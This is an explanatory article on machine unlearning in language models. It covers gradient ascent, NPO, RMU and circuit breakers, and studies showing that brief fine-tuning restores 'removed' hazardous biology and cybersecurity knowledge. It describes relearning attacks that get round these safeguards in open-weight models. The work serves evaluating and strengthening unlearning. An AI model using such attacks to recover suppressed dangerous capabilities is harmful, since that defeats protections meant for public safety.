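# Why Fine-Tuning Restores Suppressed Knowledge in Language Models

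## How language models are trained to stop showing what they know

Machine unlearning is further training, or direct editing, meant to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model while keeping the rest. Researchers have proposed using it to remove private data, copyrighted books and hazardous science from language models, because retraining a large model without that material usually costs too much. The effect often doesn't last. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested Zephyr-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 64.4% and an unlearned version 29.9%. After brief further training on five examples from the targeted domain, the unlearned version scored 62.4%.

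This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters and train them further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that fine-tuning on unrelated tasks can also undo unlearning by accident.

### Weights, hidden states and gradient steps

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure for using them. The procedure splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand long. The vector then passes through a series of layers, each of which uses its own weights to revise it based on the earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. The model computes new hidden states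 for every text it processes, using the same weights each time.

The model turns its final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then rescales the scores into probabilities. The scoring step is a linear readout. For each token, it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products. Researchers can fit their own linear readouts to hidden states from the middle layers to test whether a piece of information is present there in a simple form.

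Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how far the model's behavior is from some target. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight grows. A gradient step moves all the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $\eta$ for a small step size. The first, long phase of training runs over trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning uses the same procedure but starts from weights that are already trained and uses far less data.

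Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model on two collections of text, a forget set of examples it should lose and a retain set of examples it should keep. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, write the common form as a weighted sum of a forget loss and a retain loss. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss. The strictest standard of success is to match an oracle model, which is trained from the start without the forget set. *Continual Learning and Private Unlearning* (2022) defines unlearning as exact when nobody who inspects the unlearned model can tell it from the oracle. Relearning means fine-tuning an unlearned model and measuring how much of the lost knowledge returns, as Łucki and colleagues did with their five examples.

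### Output training

Suppose a model completes the sentence "The first crewed Moon landing took place in" with "1969" at a probability of 0.9, and suppose that the year is a single token. Output training is unlearning through a loss on probabilities of this kind. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the continuation $y$ after the prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which makes the continuation more likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign and, on the forget set, minimizes

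$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}$ is the average over the forget set. The hope is that running the optimization backwards reverses what the original training did. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reported that this was enough to make larger models forget chosen token sequences, with little or no harm to their general language modeling.

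Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) found in *Negative Preference Optimization* that gradient ascent brings a model closer to a retrained one only briefly. With further training, the model's general ability falls towards zero and its answers turn to gibberish. They attribute this collapse to the size of the steps. In a simple classifier, the push on the score of the correct answer is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of that answer. This factor is 0.1 when $p = 0.9$ and approaches 1 as $p$ approaches zero. Training therefore pushes hardest on facts that the model has already stopped giving, and because $\log p$ has no lower limit, the process has no natural stopping point.

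Gradient difference counters some of the damage by adding the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \; - \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes a common alternative that penalizes any difference between the new model's next-token probabilities and the old model's on the retain set.

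Negative preference optimization, or NPO, changes the forget term itself. Zhang and colleagues derived it from preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, by dropping the preferred answer and treating each forget example as a rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

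The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. For the Moon landing, with $\beta = 1$, this factor starts at 1, because the ratio $r$ is 1. When the probability of "1969" has dropped from 0.9 to 0.09, the factor is about 0.18, and at 0.009 it is about 0.02, so a fact the model has stopped giving hardly changes the weights. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the factor approaches 1 and NPO becomes plain gradient ascent.

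Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the benchmark introduced in *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). It contains profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 question-answer pairs, and a share of the profiles is marked as the forget set. Gradient ascent and its variants struggled to forget 10% of the profiles, while NPO with a retain term gave reasonable results at 50%. The comparison measures how closely the unlearned model behaves like a retrained one before any relearning, so a good score does not establish how much training would restore the forgotten knowledge.

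All three losses push a probability down without fixing where it should go. A model that moved the whole 0.9 from "1969" to "1968" would satisfy them, though it would then be as sure of a false date as it had been of the true one. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) raised this risk of invented answers and proposed training towards uniform outputs instead. The loss to minimize is the negative of the entropy

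$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$-th token in the vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely, which for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens means about 0.003% each, for "1969" and "1968" alike. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) calls spreading probability over the whole vocabulary costly and unnecessary, and flattens only the leading candidates. There is a further practical difficulty: the gradient shrinks as the outputs approach uniformity, which, according to *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), can make the last stretch of training slow and unstable.

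### Representation steering

Representation steering trains a model so that its hidden states on forget data move towards a chosen or random target. The best-known method is RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. RMU also produced the drop from 64.4% to 29.9% that Łucki and colleagues started from.

RMU begins by drawing a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ with entries between 0 and 1, scaled to length one. The vector stays the same for the whole run. The experimenter also picks a layer $\ell$ and a number $c$. Writing $h_\theta(t)$ for the hidden state of token $t$ at that layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(t)$ for the same hidden state in the frozen original, the loss is

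$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}} \left\| h_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \right\|^2 \; + \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}} \left\| h_\theta(t) - h_{\text{ref}}(t) \right\|^2$$

with both averages running over tokens. The first term pulls every token of the forget set towards a single point, $c\,\mathbf{u}$. The second holds hidden states on the retain set where they were, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues found it sufficient to update layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it, so the layers above keep their original weights.

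Li and colleagues chose the scale $c$ to make hidden states on the forget set unusually long as well as misdirected, because their experiments suggested that later layers have trouble processing such vectors. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang et al., 2024) points out that hidden states differ in length across inputs and layers. This makes a good value of $c$ hard to find, since the same value can stretch hidden states a lot at one layer and only a little at another. The paper describes an adaptive variant that ties the target's length to the length of the original hidden state.

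Li and colleagues tested RMU on a benchmark they had built, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its four-option questions, 3,668 in the conference version, stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The forget set for biology was research papers, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1% overall, but it fell sharply on virology and computer security, the MMLU topics closest to the forget set. Researchers still use both WMDP and RMU for comparison, for instance in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026).

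Circuit breakers come from work on harmful answers rather than on forgetting, but the mechanism is close to RMU's. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, argued that a random target is neither necessary nor the best choice. Their loss simply drives each hidden state away from its original direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CB}} = \max\left(0, \; \frac{h_\theta \cdot h_{\text{ref}}}{\|h_\theta\| \, \|h_{\text{ref}}\|}\right)$$

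The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the new hidden state and the old one. It equals 1 before training, when the two are the same, and 0 when they are at right angles. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the loss from falling further when the angle grows past 90 degrees.

The contrast with RMU is easy to see in a hidden state with only two numbers. Suppose the original state is $(3, 4)$ and RMU uses $\mathbf{u} = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $c = 20$. The RMU forget term is zero only at $(16, 12)$. The circuit-breaker loss is zero at every vector that is 90 degrees or more from the original, such as $(-4, 3)$ or $(8, -6)$. The vector's length doesn't affect this loss, so there is no scale to tune.

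Zou and colleagues added a retain term much like RMU's. The weight of their term starts at zero and grows to equal that of the circuit-breaker term by the end of training. They trained small add-on matrices and froze the model's original weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate of a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no change in general ability. The attacks used prompts, input vectors and hidden states, but none involved fine-tuning the model.

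### One fact under two losses

The Moon landing example shows how the two families differ. Under NPO, the forget example is the prompt together with the continuation "1969", and the loss depends on the probability of that continuation relative to its value before unlearning. The loss does not include the hidden states. They change as the weights change, but any change in them is acceptable as long as "1969" becomes unlikely.

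Under RMU, the forget example is the whole sentence, and the loss depends on the hidden state of each of its tokens at layer $\ell$, not on the probability of "1969". That probability falls anyway, because the later layers, which turned the old hidden states into the right year, now receive something close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$. Both methods update the weights by gradient steps, and neither singles out a weight that stores the date. Xiao and colleagues use a larger collection of such facts, 20th-century events with their dates, as one of their forget sets.

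Dang and colleagues argue that the two families of methods have much the same effect. Adding a small random vector to a hidden state raises the expected loss on the right answer, by an amount that depends on how sharply the loss curves around that state. Steering at random is then an indirect way of doing what output training does. The derivation assumes that the vector is small and averages to zero, and that the loss curves upwards nearby. RMU's target is one fixed vector, often a long one, so the argument is more convincing as an account of a shared aim than of what happens inside an RMU model.

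### Two explanations for a wrong answer

When an unlearned model no longer gives 1969, its weights may still hold what it needs to produce the date. In that case, unlearning has disrupted the route from the stored fact to the answer, and fine-tuning only has to repair that route, which can take little training. Suppression is a change of this kind, in which the model stops showing knowledge that its weights still make easy to recover.

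Alternatively, the date may be gone from the weights. Fine-tuning would then have to teach it again, which would take about as much training as teaching it to an oracle model that never saw it. This is structural removal, meaning the weights no longer make the fact easier to learn. An unlearned model could also have some facts displaced and others gone.

A method's design does not show whether it has removed knowledge or only suppressed it. Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention, listing gradient ascent and NPO under removal and RMU under suppression, but Li and colleagues presented RMU as a way to remove hazardous knowledge. Ren and colleagues add that many methods intended to remove knowledge may in practice suppress it. Accuracy straight after unlearning does not settle the question either, because a model that has lost a fact and a model that merely fails to produce it can both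 score 25%. Telling them apart requires testing the hidden states and measuring how much training the model needs to relearn the fact.

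## How to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Suppression and structural removal differ in how much training the model needs to relearn the material. After removal, relearning should take about as much training as an oracle model needs to learn the same material. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write that removing a dangerous capability entirely would be ideal, but that this has so far proved technically elusive and might damage too many beneficial uses to be practical.

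A ratio makes the cost standard precise. Let $C(\theta)$ be the amount of training that takes a model from weights $\theta$ to some chosen accuracy on the forgotten material. Then

$$R = \frac{C(\theta_{\text{unlearned}})}{C(\theta_{\text{oracle}})}$$

Suppose an oracle model, which never knew a set of historical dates, needs 200 gradient steps to learn them, and an unlearned model needs 10. The ratio is 0.05, which means the knowledge was suppressed. A ratio near 1 means structural removal. A ratio well above 1 means the unlearned model is harder to teach than the oracle. General damage to the model could cause this. The comparison is fair only if both models get the same training data, optimizer and target accuracy.

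*Position* (2026) argues for the stricter standard, that the unlearned model should at least approximately match the oracle. Under this standard, if the forget set also helped the model with something useful, the unlearned model must lose that too. The cost standard concerns only the targeted capability, so a model could meet it and still differ from the oracle in other ways.

Both standards depend on an oracle, which usually doesn't exist for knowledge from the first phase of training. Researchers would have to train a second large model from scratch to measure how long it takes to learn a fact such as the date of the Moon landing. They therefore need a test that works without an oracle.

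### Why relearning the same facts proves little

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the forgotten facts doesn't reliably show whether they were hidden or removed. If the training data include the year of the Moon landing, a model that answers "1969" afterwards may have learned it from those data. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that the number of steps or examples needed doesn't distinguish the two cases, because there is no reliable baseline for how many a model without the knowledge would need.

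Experimenters can limit the fine-tuning so that it teaches the model little, but it may then be too weak to uncover hidden knowledge. Some defenses are also designed to slow fine-tuning, which increases the number of steps needed whether or not any knowledge has been removed.

Linear probes, which read information from a model's hidden states, can miss knowledge the model still has. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, although cleverly worded prompts can still extract the knowledge. A probe can detect only what the model computes for the texts the experimenter gives it, and the weights may hold more than that.

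### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger's solution is to keep the retraining facts separate from the test facts. They randomly split facts that the model knows into two sets, T and V, and apply unlearning to both. Then they fine-tune the unlearned model on T alone and test it on V. They call this retraining on T, or RTT.

For example, their data includes the facts that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone work out the second, so if training on the first restores the second, the second must have come from the model's weights. This can happen because unlearning changed how the model processes both facts in the same way, so training that reverses the change for one may reverse it for the other.

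The definition of removal behind the test comes from information theory. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random quantity, and let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would have looked no different, apart from the randomness of training. Weights like these give no head start on the right answer.

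Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so accuracy on V stands in for it. Deeb and Roger score an unlearning method by the best result that any attack can achieve:

$$\max_{\text{Attack}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(V,T)} \left[ \text{Accuracy}_V \left( \text{Attack}_T \left( U_{T \cup V}(\theta) \right) \right) \right]$$

To compute the expression, one unlearns T and V together, attacks the resulting model with access to T only, measures accuracy on V, and averages over random splits. RTT is a single attack, so it gives only a lower bound on the maximum over all attacks. High accuracy on V shows that the information was still in the weights, but low accuracy may only mean that the attack was too weak. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so that training on T would probably not uncover V. The test also requires facts that can't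 be inferred from one another, so it can't be used for general skills such as programming.

They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts to forget | Retain set |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their years | Educational web text |
| MMLU | Exam questions from five groups of subjects with little overlap | Five other groups of subjects |
| WMDP-Deduped | 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, after strict filtering for overlap | Educational web text |
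| Random Birthdays | Invented names with random birth years | Some of the MMLU groups |

The model learned the facts in the first three during its original training, but Deeb and Roger had to add the birthdays by fine-tuning. In each experiment, T had 628 questions and V had 157.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts with gradient difference, with RMU, and with a third method that trains the model on statements of wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5% of its original value. They used plain sentences for unlearning and four-option questions for retraining and testing, because a model that has lost a fact should fail in either format.

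Gradient difference and RMU lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts more than training on wrong answers did. After RTT, accuracy returned close to its original level for every method on Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped. Deeb and Roger also found that RTT restored most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released.

### The recovery rate and its floor

Deeb and Roger summarize each experiment with a recovery rate:

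$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after RTT}}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after RTT}}$$

The original model also goes through RTT, because practice with four-option questions can raise a score by itself. If the unlearned model reaches 55% on V after retraining and the original reaches 62%, the recovery rate is 55/62, or 0.89. For facts from the first phase of training, Deeb and Roger report rates of at least 0.88 for all three methods.

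A rate of zero would not mean total removal, because a model that guesses on a four-option test still scores 25%. In the example, guessing gives 25/62, or 0.40. Subtracting the guessing score from both accuracies gives a figure that does start at zero:

$$\frac{55 - 25}{62 - 25} \approx 0.81$$

Most of the knowledge still appears to have survived after this correction. But recovery rates from different datasets aren't directly comparable, since the floor rises as the original model's accuracy falls. Deeb and Roger put the sampling error in each accuracy at up to about 5.5 percentage points, and an error of up to that size in the 55% alone could put the rate of 0.89 anywhere between 0.80 and 0.98. They also report the best accuracy over a range of training settings, which suits a worst-case test but makes each score slightly optimistic.

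Two further experiments support the main finding despite these qualifications. In one, Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed only because the retain term held them back. Using Years, they reduced the weight of RMU's retain term in steps to zero. Even when unlearning was strong enough to ruin the model's general ability, pushing accuracy on retained questions down to 25%, accuracy on the dates it was meant to remove was still high after RTT.

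The other experiment checked whether RTT can recover knowledge that is known to be there. Deeb and Roger taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and ran unlearning on the second half, so the weights trained on the birthdays stayed intact. They used other random birthdays as the retain set so that unlearning would hide only the targeted ones. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones. RTT quickly raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%.

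### Facts taught by fine-tuning

The ordinary birthdays experiment, in which all layers could change, gave different results. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 0.35. If the original model scores close to 100% on the birthdays, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 0.25, so a rate below 0.35 means very little recovery. To check that the facts were independent, Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, which scored at most 31.2%.

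The result depended on a small detail of the data. An earlier version of the dataset accidentally repeated a few names with different birthdays, and with that version RTT did recover the information. Deeb and Roger found the mistake because of a reviewer's question. When they replaced the duplicates, most of the recovery after gradient difference and training on wrong answers disappeared.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse. If they are right, the birthdays really were removed, because they had never been deeply stored. In that case, fine-tuning on unrelated material should also erase them.

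A rival explanation is that the dates are random, so the model has to memorize each birthday separately. Separate memories might be easier to erase completely. They might also be harder to restore, because training on the birthdays in T would not affect those in V.

The experiment with frozen layers counts against the second half of this explanation. Those birthdays were just as random, yet training on some of them restored others, as did training on T after RMU. The first half is harder to rule out, but it fits poorly with the results on the other datasets. The exact years of unrelated events are also fairly isolated facts, so Years should have shown less recovery than WMDP-Deduped or MMLU, but it didn't.

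Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, found separate evidence that memories from original training differ from those added by fine-tuning. They fitted a probe to distinguish passages that Pythia-70M had memorized in its original training from close paraphrases it had not memorized. They then fine-tuned the model to memorize a new string and applied the same probe to it. The probe scored 0.500, which is chance, at every depth except one, where it scored 0.521. This suggests that fine-tuned memories lack whatever the probe detected in the original ones. The model is small, with 70 million parameters, and the result doesn't show which kind of memory is easier to remove.

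Whichever explanation is right, results on the birthdays are a poor guide to how unlearning affects pretrained knowledge. Deeb and Roger recommend testing unlearning on facts the model learned in pretraining, since fine-tuned facts can make a method look more robust than it is. The same caution applies to TOFU, because models also learn about its invented authors through fine-tuning.

### A secret that returns in a few steps

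For a single short fact, it is hard to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge by how much training recovery takes, because any model can learn such a fact with little training. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny transformer, with four layers and about 810,000 parameters, to complete a sentence with a secret number. They edited different parts of the network to suppress the number, then trained the model on the number itself until its probability passed 0.9. Recovery took one training step after an edit to the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes between tokens. It took two steps after an edit to the embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and three after an edit to the feed-forward layers.

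Rupa and Andy conclude that a secret that returns in one step was never removed. That may well be true, but the step counts alone don't establish it. The unedited model, which already recalled the secret, took two steps by the same measure, so a difference of one or two steps is weak evidence. Judging removal by how much training it takes to recover the secret also requires a comparison with the same network trained on all the other text but never the secret, and that comparison is missing. If that network also needed only two or three steps, the edited models would have no measurable head start.

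They also tried training on background text that did not contain the secret. Over fifty steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.0026 in the edited model and below 0.016 in an untrained network. This rules out one easy way to recover the secret, though in image classifiers fine-tuning on retain data alone can bring forgotten examples back. The test is not equivalent to RTT, because the network held only one secret and so had no set T of other suppressed secrets to train on. A second version of the network holds nine secrets, which would be enough for a small RTT test.

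### A model too damaged to relearn

Damage to a model can also increase the amount of training it needs to relearn. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) ran the same small relearning attack on eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 documents from the forget set each time. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions before and after the attack, and accuracy on general MMLU questions before it. The original model scored 69.8% on biology and 65.7% on the general questions. DPO is the preference-optimization method from which Zhang and colleagues derived NPO, and RSV is a method that left this model almost unchanged.

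| Method | Biology after unlearning | Biology after relearning | General accuracy after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSV | 70.5% | 70.5% | 65.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Ataee and Triantafillou measure recovery as the accuracy regained, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. RMU regained 0.27, DPO 0.06, and RSV and gradient ascent about zero. A score of zero can mean that the method hid no knowledge or that it wrecked the model. DPO's low score is also misleading, because the model had lost little accuracy and regained all of it.

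Dividing the final biology accuracy by the original 69.8% separates some of these cases. The ratio is about 1 for RSV, DPO, NPO and RMU, and 0.35 for gradient ascent, which is the level expected from guessing. Successful removal would produce the same low ratio, and only the last column shows that the gradient ascent model has also lost nearly everything else.

TRIAGE looks for such damage in the gradients. For each weight, it averages the squared loss gradient over a body of text, which measures how sensitive the loss on that text is to the weight. It then compares these values before and after unlearning. On Wikipedia text unrelated to the forget set, the values shifted by 0.24% under RMU and by 15.26% under gradient ascent. Ataee and Triantafillou treat a large shift on general text as a sign of collapse rather than real resistance to relearning.

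The relearning standard is fair only if the model's general ability has survived. Ideally, the model should also learn new, unrelated facts as quickly as it did before. An oracle lacks the forgotten knowledge but can still read, reason and answer questions. The collapsed model may have to regain those abilities before it can answer anything about biology, so its resistance to relearning doesn't show whether the biology is still in its weights.

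Collapse doesn't always block recovery, either. In Deeb and Roger's test on Years, the forgotten dates came back after RMU had reduced retained accuracy to chance. In the TRIAGE experiments, gradient ascent also caused Zephyr-7B to collapse, yet that model regained 0.17 in the same attack. The two studies differ in methods, data and attack size, so their results don't conflict. Ataee and Triantafillou used one fixed setting and expect a stronger attack to recover more from every model.

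### How much returns and how fast

The recovery rate fixes the training and measures how much knowledge returns. Other measures follow relearning over time and ask how fast it goes. Earlier work often timed relearning in seconds, which depends on the hardware and reveals little about the process. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, add up the remaining error at every step instead:

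$$\text{RCD} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \left[ \Phi(\theta_t) - \Phi^* \right]$$

$\theta_t$ stands for the weights after $t$ steps of relearning, $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, and $\Phi^*$ is the error of a model fully trained on that set. The sum uses $K$ steps to approximate the full definition, which is an integral over unlimited time. On a graph of error against training steps, the relearning convergence delay is the area between the curve and its final level.

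Suppose two image classifiers both start with an error of 0.8 on a forgotten class. The first classifier's error falls to 0.2 and then to 0, for a delay of 1.0. The second's falls through 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0, for a delay of 2.0. A test at the end of training would show full recovery in both, but not that the second took longer.

For gradient descent on a convex loss, meaning one shaped like a bowl, Tran and Woo prove an upper limit on the delay:

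$$\text{RCD} \le \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_d} \left( \mathcal{L}(\theta) - \mathcal{L}^* \right)$$

The difference in brackets is how far the unlearned model's forget-set loss lies above its minimum. $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_d$ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss at the unlearned weights. When their ratio is large, the loss is steep in some directions and almost flat in others, which slows gradient descent. Tran and Woo try to raise both factors in their own unlearning method, using gradient ascent for the loss difference and random noise in the weights for the curvature ratio. Neither factor directly measures whether the model still contains information about the forget set. The loss of a real network isn't convex, so the formula is only a guide.

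Tran and Woo treat a longer delay as better. Under the cost standard, the target is an oracle's delay, and a delay longer than that may be a sign of damage. One of their experiments probably shows such damage. They had ResNet50, a standard image classifier, forget a random 30% of its training images from the TinyImageNet dataset. An earlier method, SALUN, produced a long delay, but the resulting model's accuracy on the retained images was 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for a model retrained without the forgotten images. Tran and Woo's method also produced a long delay, but its accuracy was much closer to the retrained model's.

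Their results for image generation were the opposite. They took a version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, that an existing method had trained to stop producing nude images, and added their noise to the unlearning. The nudity score fell from 0.413 to 0.224, so judging by its outputs, the model seemed to forget better. But the delay also fell, from 538.0 to 524.1, so the model relearned slightly faster. This experiment used the Adam optimizer because plain gradient descent doesn't work for training Stable Diffusion, and Tran and Woo suspect that the optimizer influenced the result. If so, a delay measured with one optimizer may not predict how long relearning takes with another.

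## What rotating a subspace means, and how it differs from erasing one

Relearning experiments show that knowledge often survives unlearning, but they don't show how unlearning hides it. One possible explanation is that unlearning moves information from some directions of the hidden state to others, while the later layers still read the old directions. Fine-tuning would then only have to realign the information with the directions those layers read, which could take very little training.

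A direction is a vector of length one, and a subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. For example, two directions at right angles span a plane. Rotating a subspace turns the part of the hidden state that lies inside it and leaves the rest unchanged, while erasing the subspace sets that part to zero.

### Four changes to a hidden state

Suppose a later layer multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$. The table lists four ways unlearning could change $h$, and what the layer would then have to compute to get its old result, $Wh$.

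| Change | New hidden state | Invertible? | What the later layer must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | $Rh$, with $R$ orthogonal | Yes | $WR^\top$ |
| Shift | $h + cu$ | Yes | $W$, followed by subtracting $cWu$ |
| Scaling | $ah$, with $a \neq 0$ | Yes | $W/a$ |
| Projection | $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$ | No | No matrix works, unless $W$ already ignored $v$ |

A matrix is orthogonal if $R^\top R = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths and angles, and the transpose undoes the rotation:

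$$(WR^\top)(Rh) = W(R^\top R)h = Wh$$

Orthogonal matrices also include reflections. *RCPU* (2025), which uses them to repair language models after pruning, notes that researchers commonly call them all rotations.

A shift adds the same vector to every state, so it changes the layer's result by a constant. Combining rotations and shifts preserves all the information in a hidden state. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) relies on this property when it rotates a model's hidden states for other languages to resemble those for English. If the model then judges claims better, the gain can't come from discarding distracting information.

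Scaling is a special case because many language models bring the hidden state to a fixed length before a layer processes it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) gives the usual formula as $\sqrt{d}\,h/\|h\|$, where $d$ is the number of entries in $h$. This step cancels a uniform scaling but not a rotation. Lengthening the hidden state can still cause problems, because each layer adds its output to the state, and the same output has less relative effect on a longer state.

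Only the projection loses information. It deletes the component of $h$ along the direction $v$, so two states that differ only along $v$ become identical.

### An example with two numbers

Take the hidden state $h = (3, 1)$ and a readout of $(1, 0)$, which returns the first number, 3. A rotation by 90 degrees gives

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Rh = (-1, 3)$$

The old readout, $(1, 0)$, now returns $-1$. The 3 is still in the hidden state, but as the second coordinate, so the readout $(0, 1)$ returns it. The table's formula gives the same readout, since $(1, 0)R^\top = (0, 1)$.

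Projecting out the first coordinate turns both the state $(3, 1)$ and the state $(5, 1)$ into $(0, 1)$. No readout can then return 3 for one and 5 for the other, so the information is gone at that layer.

The size of a change therefore doesn't show whether later layers can undo it. The rotation moved $(3, 1)$ by about 4.5 units and lost nothing, while the projection moved it by 3 units and lost the first number.

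The rotation is harmless because it turns the whole state together. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when training turns features separately. A feature is a concept or pattern that the network represents as a direction. Suppose the direction that carries the 3 turns by 90 degrees and the direction that carries the 1 stays where it is. Both numbers now lie along the second coordinate, and the state is $(0, 4)$, which contains only their sum, so no readout can separate them. If the direction turned by only 60 degrees, a readout could still recover the 3 by doubling the first coordinate, but this would also double any noise there.

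Masip and colleagues measure this crowding with a feature's allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the vector that represents feature $i$, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. A feature's capacity is 1 when it is at right angles to every other feature. In the example, capacity falls to 0.5 for both features after the 90-degree turn. Masip and colleagues argue that adjusting the readouts can restore lost performance as long as features keep their full capacity, but later layers cannot make up for capacity lost when features overlap or fade. They tested the framework on a toy model and on an image classifier that learned its classes in stages. Neither experiment involved unlearning, but the same geometry would apply to it.

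### How small the repair is

Now suppose the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and unlearning rotates it by an angle $\theta$ in one plane, spanned by directions $p$ and $q$. The rotation is

$$R = I + (\cos\theta - 1)(pp^\top + qq^\top) + \sin\theta\,(qp^\top - pq^\top)$$

To repair a square matrix $W$ that takes this state as input, fine-tuning must add $W(R^\top - I)$ to it. This correction has rank 2, so it is the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows. Each has $2 \times 4{,}096 = 8{,}192$ entries, so 16,384 numbers specify the correction. The number of entries in $W$ is $4{,}096^2$, or about 16.8 million, roughly a thousand times as many.

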